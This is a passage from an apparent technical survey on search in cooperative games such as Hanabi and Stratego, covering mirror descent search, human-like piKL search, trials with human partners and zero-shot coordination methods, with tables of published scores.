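The term 2*e* is the sum of the gains each player expects separately, and −7*e*² corrects for the cases in which both change. When *e* is small, *e*² is much smaller, so the gains outweigh the losses. The average is highest at *e* = 1/7, where it is about 5.14, and falls below the original 5 once *e* exceeds 2/7.

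The next table applies the mirror descent formula to this game, assuming each player changes 1% of the time under the blueprint. Changing is then worth 0.93 points more than keeping, since the other player occasionally changes too.

| Step size *η* | Probability that each player changes | Team's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (blueprint) | 1.0% | 5.02 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 5.05 |
| 2 | 6.1% | 5.10 |
| 3 | 14.1% | 5.14 |
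| 4 | 29.4% | 4.98 |
| 5 | 51.4% | 4.18 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 0.11 |

A single searcher would do better in this game, because one player changing alone earns 6 points. If both players start with the same probability and always make the same update, they can never divide the roles and can't earn more than 5.14 points. Having everyone search is more useful in longer games, where the players can improve different moves.

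Sokota and colleagues prove that this works for cooperative games in general. If every player makes a mirror descent update at every decision, using exact values and a small enough step size, the team's expected score cannot fall, and it rises if the update changes the policy at all. The proof relies on the expected score being a smooth function of all the players' probabilities. As the step size shrinks, the effects of interactions between the changes shrink faster than the effects of the separate changes, so a small enough step in an uphill direction raises the score.

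The blueprint must give every action a positive probability at every decision. The formula only multiplies probabilities, so an action that starts at zero stays there however good it is. The step must also be small enough, but the theorem doesn't include a limit. In the example, step sizes up to 3 are safe and 4 is too large, but in Hanabi nobody can calculate the limit in advance.

Mirror descent's small steps also can't replace a search for joint deviations. If the sender always sends 0 and the receiver always passes, apart from occasional random actions, neither gains by changing alone. Mirror descent therefore leaves the team with about 6 points, while joint policy search finds the two changes that lead to the solution.

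### What the program plays in practice

Unlike the policy in the theorem, the program in the Hanabi experiments always takes the action with the highest new probability instead of choosing at random according to the new probabilities. This can turn a very small probability into certainty, which is a larger change than the small step the theorem assumes.

The formula shows when the program leaves the blueprint's favourite action *b* for another action *a*. It does so if

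*q*(*a*) − *q*(*b*) > (1/*η*) · ln( π_b(*b*) / π_b(*a*) )

The experiments used a step size of 20. If the blueprint gives *b* a probability of 99% and *a* 1%, mirror descent search chooses *a* only if the estimated gain exceeds 0.23 points. The threshold falls to 0.11 points at 90% and 10%, and to 0.01 at 55% and 45%. SPARTA's threshold is 0.05 points regardless of the blueprint's probabilities. Mirror descent search therefore readily changes decisions where the blueprint gives the actions similar probabilities, and rarely takes actions that would surprise a partner who expects it to follow the blueprint.

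This rule would not stop both players from changing in the game with payoffs of 5, 6 and 0, because each would see a gain of 0.93 points, well above the 0.23 they need. As with SPARTA, the evidence that the method works in Hanabi is therefore its scores.

### Scores and times in Hanabi

Sokota and colleagues trained a blueprint and a belief network, then let both players search with 10,000 samples per decision. They tested ordinary two-player Hanabi and the seven-card version used for Learned Belief Search. The blueprints averaged 24.23 or 24.24 points in the ordinary game and 23.66 or 23.67 in the seven-card game.

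| Game | Search | Beliefs | Seconds per move | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cards | SPARTA, one searcher | Learned | 1 | 24.52 |
| Five cards | SPARTA, multi-agent | Exact | 450 | 24.61 |
| Five cards | RL search, multi-agent | Exact | 180 | 24.62 |
| Five cards | Mirror descent search | Learned | 2 | 24.62 |
| Seven cards | SPARTA, one searcher | Learned | 1 | 24.17 |
| Seven cards | RL search, multi-agent | Learned, with fine-tuning | 310 | 24.18 |
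| Seven cards | Mirror descent search | Learned | 2 | 24.28 |

In the ordinary game, mirror descent search matched the best multi-agent methods in about a hundredth of the time, even though its beliefs were approximate. It saves part of that time by skipping the final check that SPARTA and RL search use to decide whether to follow the new policy.

In the seven-card game, its lead of 0.10 points over multi-agent RL search is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real. This supports the claim that the method copes better with more private information. But Learned Belief Search had already scored 24.26 in this game with a blueprint of the same strength and only one player searching. Having both players search improved on that score little, if at all.

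The effect of the step size supports the theory more directly. In the seven-card game, the score rose with the step size and then fell, as in the small example. With very large steps, the search could make the team play worse than the blueprint, because the players' beliefs no longer matched their behaviour.

Mirror descent search also works with larger teams, where multi-agent SPARTA is impractical. Ataraxos uses it in Hanabi with a step size of 30. The table gives Ataraxos's average scores, with the share of perfect games in brackets.

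| Players | Nobody searches | One player searches | Everyone searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.612 (77.6%) | 24.780 (84.8%) | 24.863 (89.9%) |
| 4 | 24.466 (68.5%) | 24.683 (77.7%) | 24.852 (88.4%) |
| 5 | 23.485 (26.8%) | 24.008 (39.2%) | 24.410 (58.1%) |

The extra searchers added 0.04 points with two players, 0.08 with three and 0.40 with five. Each additional searcher contributed less than the one before. In the five-player game, the first added 0.52 points and the fifth added 0.02, which is within the noise.

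### From Hanabi to Stratego

The same framework led to the November 2025 work on Stratego. In Stratego, two opponents each arrange 40 pieces whose types the other cannot see. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, far too many for a search over public beliefs.

Ordinary mirror descent isn't suitable for games between opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, each player keeps adjusting to the other, so their strategies cycle. Sokota and colleagues therefore used *magnetic* mirror descent, which also pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy, such as choosing at random. They first tried it on small games in which players can't see each other's moves, including a version of noughts and crosses. Search that started from random play reduced an approximate measure of how badly an opponent could beat the program from 78 to 50 on a scale of 100. A policy trained for a million steps reached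 37 without search.

Sokota and colleagues combined this search with a much stronger trained policy in Ataraxos, a Stratego program. On each turn, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces from a belief network and runs 1,000 rollouts, each 40 moves long. It then makes one magnetic mirror descent update and samples its move from the new probabilities. The whole process takes about 1.3 seconds. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Its training cost less than $8,000.

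Tests of different settings show how important it is to stay close to the trained policy. They use Elo ratings, in which a player rated 100 points higher can expect to score about 64%.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Trained policy without search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search that assumes the opponent plays at random | 2148 |
| Search without the pull towards the reference policy | 2174 |
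| Search without the pull towards the trained policy | 1733 |

Search raised the rating by 123 points, but without the pull towards the trained policy, the rating fell far below that for no search. The cause is probably different from the one in Hanabi, where large steps mislead a partner who is relying on the blueprint. In Stratego, Sokota and colleagues found that the unrestricted search exploited peculiarities of the trained policy, which it used to simulate the opponent, and that its moves then failed against other opponents.

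Much of Ataraxos's strength comes from training. In Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces per side, the trained policy without search beat Niemeijer 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. With search, it won a second series 31 to 14, with 5 draws.

Because the search imitates a single training update, extra computing time can make its estimates more accurate but cannot improve the policy beyond what one update allows. Sokota and colleagues suggest combining the search with methods that solve a limited part of the game during play, so that a program could keep improving its decision as long as it has time.

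## Search kept close to human play, and its trials with people

Search is safest for a team when it stays close to the policy that the other players expect. If the partner is a person, that policy is ordinary human play, which a program has to learn from examples. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, a search method that stays close to a model of human play. A later program based on piKL, called piKL3, has played Hanabi with people in two trials.

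### Why self-play conventions confuse people

Programs that learn by playing with copies of themselves can develop conventions that no person would guess. BAD, for example, learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card is playable. Suppose a search program has a blueprint with this convention, and its human partner holds a playable new card and an old red 4 that is not yet playable. In the rollouts, the simulated partner responds to "red" by playing the new card, so the hint gets a high value. A person may well play the red 4 instead, and the team would lose a life.

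The program can misread the person too. If the person hints "red" because a red card is playable, the program concludes that its own newest card is probably playable. More rollouts cannot correct either mistake, because they all use the same wrong conventions.

People also read meaning into a program's choices. Fukushima and colleagues examined 2,035 games that people played with one of three rule-based programs. Two of the programs choose hints by reasoning about intent, while the third, Outer, simply gives informative ones. Based only on the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, 38% to 41% of people's plays should have failed with each program. With Outer, 34.4% failed, but with the better of the other two, only 14.4% did. Two of the 228 participants made more than half of the plays, but the difference also appeared when the researchers compared games the same person played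 with different programs.

A wrong prediction about a partner does more harm than one about an opponent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the program expects 3 points but gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it picks the branch that could earn 8 points but gets 1 because its partner chooses the wrong reply.

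### How piKL chooses a move

piKL starts with behavioural cloning, which means training a policy to predict the moves recorded in human games. This policy, the clone, gives each action *a* a probability π_h(*a*). The program then uses search to estimate the action's value *Q*(*a*), and combines the two:

*P*(*a*) = π_h(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*) / Σ_c π_h(*c*) · exp(*Q*(*c*)/*λ*)

This is the mirror descent update with a human model as the blueprint and 1/*λ* as the step size. A large *λ* keeps the program close to human play, and a small one favours the action with the highest estimated value. The "KL" in the name stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the human model's.

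The guarantee for mirror descent doesn't carry over, because it assumes that every player makes the update, and a human partner does not.

For example, suppose Ann's clone would play a certain card with probability 90% and discard it with probability 10%. In one position, discarding is worth 1 point more on average. In another, the team has one life left and the card will probably fail, so discarding is worth 15 points more. The table shows how often piKL discards:

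| *λ* | Discarding is 1 point better | Discarding is 15 points better |
|---|---|---|
| Clone without search | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 10.9% | 33.2% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 45.1% | nearly 100% |
| 0.2 | 94.3% | nearly 100% |

With *λ* at 2, the program mostly plays as humans do when little is at stake, but it almost always avoids the disaster. With *λ* at 0.2, it usually abandons the human move to gain a single point.

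Jacob and colleagues found that, in cooperative games, always taking the most probable action works better than choosing at random. In this example, the greedy version discards only if discarding is worth at least *λ* · ln 9, or about 2.2*λ*, more points. The threshold is 4.4 points when *λ* is 2 and 0.44 points when it is 0.2.

### Predicting people's moves in Hanabi

Jacob and colleagues trained their clone on about 236,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena and kept another 4,000 for testing. They used the clone as the blueprint for single-agent SPARTA, with 10,000 rollouts per move. They used a learned belief network instead of exact beliefs because people make moves the clone never would.

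The next table shows how often the program's preferred move matched the human's in the test games, and how many points the greedy version averaged in self-play. When both players searched, each assumed the other was following the clone.

| *λ* | Human moves predicted | Score, one searcher | Score, both search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary search) | 25.3% | 22.78 | 19.98 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.07 | 23.72 |
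| 1 | 60.2% | 22.76 | 23.39 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 22.41 | 22.93 |
| 10 | slightly above 63.6% | 21.45 | 21.98 |
| Clone without search | 63.6% | 19.72 | 19.72 |

Ordinary search chose a different move from the human player about three times in four, even though its blueprint imitated people. A human-like blueprint is therefore not enough to make search human-like. One likely reason is that several actions in Hanabi often have almost the same value, so small differences or sampling noise determine which one ranks highest. When values are this close, piKL follows the clone.

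With *λ* at 10, piKL predicted human moves slightly better than the clone, though the difference was within the noise. When both players searched, it scored about two points more than the clone, a gain too large to be noise. Jacob and colleagues examined some of the games and found that the clone made many mistakes it had learned from its training data. piKL used the same signals but avoided many of these mistakes, and was particularly good at not losing all three lives.

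The last column also supports the idea that small changes make it safer for both players to search. Adding a second searcher lowered the score by 2.8 points without the pull towards the clone, but raised it by 0.65 with *λ* at 0.5.

Similar experiments in chess and Go provide stronger evidence that search can improve a model of human play. Adding Monte Carlo tree search to a clone of chess players rated 1900 to 1999 raised its accuracy from 53.2% to 54.3%. In Go, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5% on professional games. The standard errors were about 0.1 points. With some of the settings that improved accuracy, the clone with search also won over 90% of games against the clone alone.

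*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) reports much larger gains for the strongest chess players. Its program uses an engine's search results to adjust the predictions of Maia-3, a recent model of human chess. For blitz players rated over 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. For players rated 2500 to 2800, the improvement in the probability given to the human moves was below 1%. However, the program had search results for these players only in slower games, about 6% of the data, so the comparison doesn't show that search is useless for predicting their moves.

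### Training a best response to a clone

Even a perfect imitation of a person might not be that person's best partner. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a best response, a policy that scores as high as possible with a fixed partner. They used a clone of human play as that partner.

They tested the method in Overcooked, where two cooks prepare and deliver soup. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained two clones to imitate the players, each on a separate half of the data. One clone was the partner in training, and the other stood in for a person in the tests. Programs trained in self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the test clone. The best response to the training clone did considerably better with the test clone than they did. The pattern was the same with real people, though weaker.

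Carroll and colleagues also tried a planning program in two of the kitchens. It did well when its model of its partner was the exact clone it was playing with. When it used the other clone as its model, it could do much worse, because the two cooks got stuck. Lookahead with a human model can therefore fail badly if the model is only roughly right.

In Hanabi, a best response to the Board Game Arena clone averaged 23.19 points when paired with it, while two copies of the clone averaged 19.72. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, suspected that part of this improvement came from exploiting the clone's flaws. The clone has seen few strange hints, so its reactions to them are more or less accidental. If one such hint happens to make the clone play the right card, the best response learns to give that hint, even though it would only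 puzzle a person.

The amount of human data also makes a large difference. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025), programs play with networks trained to resemble experienced players from another Hanabi website. A best response to a clone trained on 1,858 games averaged 19.41 points with these networks, compared with 22.59 when the clone was trained on about 101,000. The second result may be inflated, because the test networks learned from the same games. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that only play with people can fully validate such partners. None of the programs they tested searched during play.

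### The three steps of piKL3

piKL3 uses the pull towards human play three times: to build a better human model, to train a best response to it, and to search during the game.

**Stronger human-like games.** The clone tends to play worse than the people it imitates, so a best response to it gets little practice with good partners. Hu and colleagues therefore had piKL play 250,000 games with itself, keeping its play close to the original clone's. Each player in each game got a random *λ* near 1, 2, 5 or 10, to represent different levels of skill. They then trained a new network to imitate these games, with the approximate *λ* as an input so that it can play at different levels.

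The new network averaged 21.81 points in self-play when set to imitate players with a *λ* around 10, and 22.66 with a *λ* around 1. Generating the games took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors, but the researchers needed to do it only once.

**A human-like best response.** Next, they trained a best response to the new network. It learned by Q-learning, as RL search does, but chose its actions by a different rule. Instead of taking the action with the highest estimated value, it chose the one that maximises

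*Q*(*a*) + *λ* · ln π_h(*a*)

with *λ* set to 0.1. An action that people choose half the time gets an advantage of 0.62 points over one that they choose once in a thousand cases. The advantage affects only which action the program picks, and *Q* still estimates the team's score. An unusual hint therefore has to offer a real improvement before the program prefers it to a normal one.

This policy averaged 22.99 to 23.34 points with the new human model, depending on the skill level. That is more than the human model scored with itself at the same levels.

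**Search against blunders.** People sometimes create positions that rarely or never came up in training, where a network's choices can be arbitrarily bad. piKL3 therefore runs 5,000 rollouts before each move, using the belief network and other techniques from Learned Belief Search. It simulates its own later moves with the best-response policy and its partner's with a version of the human model that doesn't need to know the partner's level.

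This time piKL stays close to the best response instead of the original clone. The constraint is strong (*λ* = 2) because the search is mainly meant to prevent serious mistakes. If the network selects a card that would probably cost the last life, the rollouts quickly show the loss, as in the earlier 15-point example. But the search needs a reasonable belief about the cards, so if the belief network is also wrong in an unfamiliar position and treats the card as playable, the rollouts will make the blunder look good.

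### One game each with 56 people

For the first trial, Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through social media, a board game site and Hanabi discussion groups. Each tester was to play one game with piKL3, one with a plain best response to the original clone, and one with a human expert. Each expert had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Usernames were random, chat was off, and both programs waited before moving so that testers wouldn't recognize them by their timing.

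The table gives average scores and standard errors, with lost games counting as 0. The testers rated their own skill.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
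| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperformed the human experts as a partner for this mixed group. Its lead of 2.64 points is about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two sets of games as independent, so it could easily be due to chance. Comparing the two partners within each tester's own games might be more precise, but we can't do that from the published standard errors.

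The scores also vary widely from game to game, with a standard deviation of about 11 points in the games with human experts. This is roughly the spread we would see if a third of those games ended at 0 and the rest averaged 22 points. If we assume the same 22-point average for the other partners, the team lost all its lives in about 19 of the 56 games with experts, 13 with the plain best response and 12 with piKL3. The trial therefore mostly compares how often teams lost all their lives.

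The two programs are practically tied, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. piKL3 leads by 0.45 points, a quarter of the standard error of the difference. Most of that lead comes from one game. The figures for the two newcomers imply that one scored 20 with piKL3 and the other scored 0. Without those 20 points, the lead would shrink to 0.09.

Expert testers did much better with other experts than with either program. They probably shared conventions even without having met, because the advanced community has settled on a few well-known systems. The clone's training games came from a different website and averaged only 15.88 points, so the programs had relatively little exposure to this style of play.

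### Repeated games with experts

In the second trial, Hu and colleagues tested both programs with expert partners, expecting piKL3 to do better. Each expert played up to 20 games, switching programs after every game, and earned $0.60 per point. The experts knew which program they were playing with.

| | Plain best response | piKL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 111 | 113 |
| Average score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 |
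| Perfect games | 22.52% ± 3.96% | 31.86% ± 4.38% |

piKL3 did better on both measures. Hu and colleagues report p-values of 0.097 for the difference in average score and 0.058 for the difference in perfect games. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the programs were equally good, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

These p-values match a one-sided test, which counts only differences in piKL3's favour. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted that direction, but a two-sided test would give about 0.19 and 0.11. Both calculations also seem to treat all the games as independent, although the same experts played many of them. Some experts may have suited one program better than others, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

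The evidence is encouraging but weak. If piKL3 really is one point better and scores vary as much as they did here, a two-sided test would need about 520 games with each program to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Whether search deserves the credit

Even a clear win in the second trial would not have shown that search during play helps, because piKL3 differs from the plain best response in all three steps: it trained with a better human model, it was trained to stay close to human moves, and it searches. Either of the first two changes could account for the whole improvement.

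Hu and colleagues didn't compare piKL3 with the same best response without the final search. They say they couldn't collect enough games to test the components separately. Their scores with simulated partners don't show the effect of the final search either, because those scores are for the best response before the search was added.

Search contributed indirectly, since piKL generated the games for the stronger human model. But the trials don't measure that contribution separately, and a program could use such a model without searching during play.

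### Trials since 2022

The clearest human trial of search since then used chess. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a program called Allie on human games and tested it with and without search. They wanted Allie to match each opponent's level of play. People on the site Lichess played 7,483 games against several versions of Allie and an earlier human-like program.

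| Version | Average difference from opponents' level (Elo) | Performance against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 127 | 2136 |
| 50 rollouts per move | 80 | 2318 |
| More rollouts where people would think longer | 49 | 2528 |

The last version also used 50 rollouts per move on average. Search made Allie a better match for strong players without making it less human-like. It predicted 55.9% of human moves with search and 55.7% without. This is good evidence that a little search can correct the weaknesses of a clone. But chess players see the whole board and play against each other, so the trial provides no evidence about interpreting a partner's signals.

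Trials with hidden information or cooperation have varied other things. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* (2022) describes Diplodocus, which extends piKL to a seven-player board game of shifting alliances, played without conversation. Diplodocus assumes other players have various values of *λ* and uses a low value itself. In 200 games with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus averaged 26% and 27% of the available points. A best response to a clone averaged 23%, and DORA, a program that learned by self-play without human data, averaged 13%. With standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points, only the lead over DORA is convincing. Because DORA also searches during play, that lead is evidence for staying close to human play but provides little evidence about search itself.

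*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a cooperative test. Its program helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. The program learned with a piKL model of human builders as its partner. Building alone, this model completed 91% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for people and 71% for an ordinary clone, so it seems to have been a good choice of partner.

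In an earlier experiment with a simulated person, removing search during play made no measurable difference. The assistant built 27.0% of the house with search and 27.3% without, and its partner needed 158 actions in both cases. The network had learned from moves chosen by search, so search may still have mattered in training. Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. An assistant trained by imitation scored 1.7 and a human expert scored 4.0. They did not test a version without search with these people.

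Other recent trials compare whole programs. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based program and a program trained by reinforcement learning. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested three types of learned partner with 119 people. Neither compares a program with and without search, and no published trial seems to do so with human partners in a cooperative game with hidden information.

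Such a trial would also have to measure more than the score. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that a Hanabi team's final score only weakly predicted how much the person liked the program. A search that prevents a few disastrous games could raise the average score without making the program's hints easier to understand.

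## Partners whose conventions are unknown

piKL3 could learn a model of its partners from a large collection of human games. A program that meets a stranger has no such record and shares no blueprint with them. It can still search, but it has to guess which policy the partner follows. A wrong guess distorts both its beliefs about the cards and its rollouts.

### A hint read with the wrong convention

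*Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two equally good Hanabi policies. In one, the hint "green" also tells the partner that their rightmost card is playable, while in the other the hint "yellow" does. Each policy works well with a copy of itself but badly with the other.

Suppose Ann's program follows the green policy and Ben follows the yellow one. Before Ben's turn, Ann thinks there is a 30% chance that her rightmost card is playable. Ben then hints "green", and the literal content of the hint doesn't change that probability. The table shows the probability Bayes' rule gives under different assumptions about how Ben chooses his hints.

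| Ann's assumption about Ben | Chance of "green" if the card is playable | Chance of "green" if it is not | Belief that the card is playable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green policy | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| Yellow policy (correct) | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Either policy, equally likely | 45% | 15% | 56% |
| Ignores that card when hinting | equal | equal | 30% |

Ben's hint makes the card less likely to be playable, but Ann's belief that it is playable rises to 77%, so she will probably play it and lose a life. More rollouts cannot correct this error, as with piKL's human partners. Ben would also misread Ann's hints.

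SPARTA's players can avoid false beliefs by repeating each other's searches, but this requires a shared blueprint and search procedure.

Ann could instead treat Ben's policy as another hidden fact. If she first gives each policy a 50% probability, the hint "green" raises the green policy to 65%, because that policy produces the hint more often. If she then plays the card and it fails, the yellow policy becomes more likely, at 67%. *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (2022) applies this idea to two-player Hanabi. Its program jointly estimates its own hand and which of several known policies the partner is following. In one experiment, the partner's actual policy is on the list, but a stranger's policy may not be. Learning from failed plays is also limited, because each failure loses one of the team's three lives.

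### Self-play, cross-play and zero-shot coordination

In self-play, both players share every convention. Cross-play pairs a program with one from a separate training run or a different designer. The goal of zero-shot coordination is to cooperate well with a new partner without prior agreement. Researchers usually measure this by cross-play between programs trained with the same algorithm but different random seeds.

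The table shows how well three training methods do in two-player Hanabi. Muglich and colleagues measured the first two. The scores for the third come from *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026).

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) | 23.97 | 6.26 |
| Other-Play | 23.1 | 16.88 |
| High-entropy training | 24.48 | 24.47 |

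SAD, one of SPARTA's blueprints, develops different conventions each time it is trained. Other-Play, from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), discourages this by showing each player a randomly relabelled version of the game during training. One player's green may be the other's yellow, so a convention that depends on a particular colour fails. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) achieves a similar effect by strongly rewarding programs for keeping their choices random during training. After training, the programs always take their most probable action.

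With cross-play scores this high, a searching program could probably use its own policy to model a partner from another run. But that partner would still come from the same algorithm. *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation* reports that Rainbow, an older learning program, averages 22.01 points with itself and less than one point with either of two rule-based programs.

The same method can give different results when different researchers use it. Ruhdorfer and colleagues cite a cross-play score of 22.07 from the original Other-Play experiments, over five points more than Muglich and colleagues got. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how robust such methods are to implementation details. The creators of Other-Play regard high cross-play scores as necessary for playing well with people, which does not mean they are sufficient.

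### Searching with beliefs from many policies

Muglich and colleagues tried to make search work with unfamiliar partners by training a belief network, similar to the one in Learned Belief Search, on several policies at once. The network's input doesn't identify the policy that produced a game, so it has to infer the conventions from the earlier moves. On games played by a policy left out of its training, it predicted the cards almost as accurately as a network trained on that policy.

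They then used this network for search. They had 13 SAD and 12 Other-Play policies, chose six of each as a training pool, and kept the remaining seven SAD and six Other-Play policies as test partners. The searching player started from a best response to the pool and used 200 rollouts for each legal move. Each rollout drew Ann's hand from the belief network and her simulated partner at random from the pool.

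| Test partners | Beliefs learned from | No search | Search, beliefs from one policy | Search, beliefs from six policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | SAD | 10.29 | 11.32 | 12.01 |
| Other-Play | Other-Play | 17.49 | 17.81 | 18.31 |
| Other-Play | SAD | 17.49 | 18.47 | 18.54 |

With SAD partners, search added 1.72 points. The standard errors are about one point, but the researchers' permutation test gives a p-value of about 0.002 for this gain. A network that learned from only one policy achieved 60% of the gain. The advantage of learning from six policies instead of one is less certain, with a one-tailed p-value of about 0.08.

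In the last row of the table, where the partners are Other-Play policies, beliefs from a single SAD policy did almost as well as beliefs from six, although one SAD policy's conventions are a poor guide even to other SAD policies. Much of the benefit with these partners may therefore come from looking ahead using plausible guesses about the hidden hands, and little from understanding the partner's signals. If so, the row is weaker evidence than Muglich and colleagues suggest that their beliefs carry over to a different kind of partner.

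Giving the best response access to the belief network's internal memory during training worked as well as search. It raised the scores without search to 12.36 with SAD partners and 18.30 with Other-Play partners. Adding search raised each score by only about 0.1 points, which was not significant.

The rollouts also make limited use of what the program learns during the game. The belief network may infer Ben's convention from his earlier hints, but the simulated partner is still a random member of the pool, and half of these partners might misread a hint that Ben would understand. The network was also trained on games in which both players used the same policy, and an unfamiliar partner leads to positions that were rare in those games. *Off-Team Learning* identifies this mismatch as a problem for both learned beliefs and learned policies, and tries to reduce it by giving more weight to training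 games that resemble play with a different partner.

### Taking actions at face value

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, take the opposite approach and train programs to do without conventions. The program interprets all past actions as if the players had followed a fixed policy π₀, but assumes that everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. If π₀ chooses at random, a partner's choice of hint reveals nothing beyond its literal content. The program values an action *a* after the history *τᵢ* as

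*Q*(*a* | *τᵢ*) = E[ score if the player takes *a* and everyone then follows π₁ ]

where the average is over hidden cards drawn from the belief that π₀ implies. The program still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on their literal content.

In the sender-receiver game, the messages 0 and 1 have no literal content, so a receiver trained with off-belief learning ignores them and passes for 6 points. Two strangers from perfect self-play teams would average only 5, because they would use the same code half the time and opposite codes half the time. If the sender could also reveal the bit directly for a one-point penalty, players trained with off-belief learning would learn to do so and score 9.

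Hu and colleagues prove that a given π₀ leads to a unique π₁, so separate training runs should in principle arrive at the same policy. In Hanabi, this level-1 policy, which uses no conventions, averages 20.92 points in self-play. Researchers can repeat the process with π₁ as the new π₀ to train a level-2 policy, and so on. A level-2 player assumes that its partner gives useful hints and has a reason for passing up an attractive action.

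Off-belief learning doesn't involve search during play, but it gives a searcher a safer starting point. Ann can compute a face-value belief exactly from card counts and hints, without knowing Ben's policy. In the earlier example, this belief would be 30%, which is much closer to the correct 18% than 77% is.

Face-value beliefs don't predict what Ben will do next, which Ann's rollouts still require. If Ben does follow the level-1 policy, these beliefs also leave out information, because his hints then reveal more than their literal content. In that case, Ann should interpret his hints using the level-1 policy, as a level-2 player does.

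### A test with human-like partners

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge of Dizdarević and colleagues provides a common test for such methods. Its test partners, called human proxies, began as clones, which are models trained to imitate human play in games from hanab.live. The researchers then improved them with reinforcement learning that penalized departures from the clones' play. In two-player self-play, the clones lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of games, while the finished proxies did so in at most 0.1%. The proxies matched 63% of human moves, 3 to 8 percentage points fewer than the clones.

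Competitors may train on only 3,079 human games, 1,858 of them with two players. They register in advance and get 1,000 games with the proxies, which stay on the researchers' server so that nobody can train against them. Lost games count as 0.

| Method | Two players, average | Two players, median | Three players, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | not tested |
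| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 |
| Best response to a population of self-play programs | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by reinforcement learning | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with a description of H-Group conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 |

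DeepSeek-R1, a general language model, played only 100 games in each setting. Proxies playing together average 22.76 points in two-player games and 20.86 in three-player games.

Off-belief learning came closest to the proxies' own two-player score without using any human games. The proxies imitate players who use an elaborate convention system, so this result suggests that a program can cooperate fairly well with such players if it gives informative hints and doesn't infer too much from theirs.

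Search during play, which none of these methods uses, could prevent some of the worst results. Other-Play, for example, has a median score of 19 but an average of 13.91. If the games it didn't lose averaged about 20 points, it lost all its lives in roughly 30% of its games. Looking ahead before risking the last life might prevent many of these losses.

The table also shows that a partner model can predict moves well and still be useless for rollouts. The clone was the best of the competing methods at predicting human moves in recorded games, but the worst at playing. Rollouts that used it to simulate the partner would soon reach positions it handles badly, so even good actions would appear to lead to very poor results.

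More training data of the same kind might not fully solve this. All the released two-player games ended with at least 13 points, so they contain little information about how people play when a game is going badly.

### What Yōkai adds to the results from Hanabi

Near-perfect cross-play in Hanabi might mean that researchers have solved zero-shot coordination, or that they have adapted their methods to Hanabi. Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested which is true with Yōkai, a cooperative game in which players arrange face-down cards into groups by colour. On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards, moves one card, and then either reveals or places a hint card. A hint card can show several colours, and the rules don't require the hint to be true. The players can end the game early for a higher score, but they get little or nothing if the groups are wrong.

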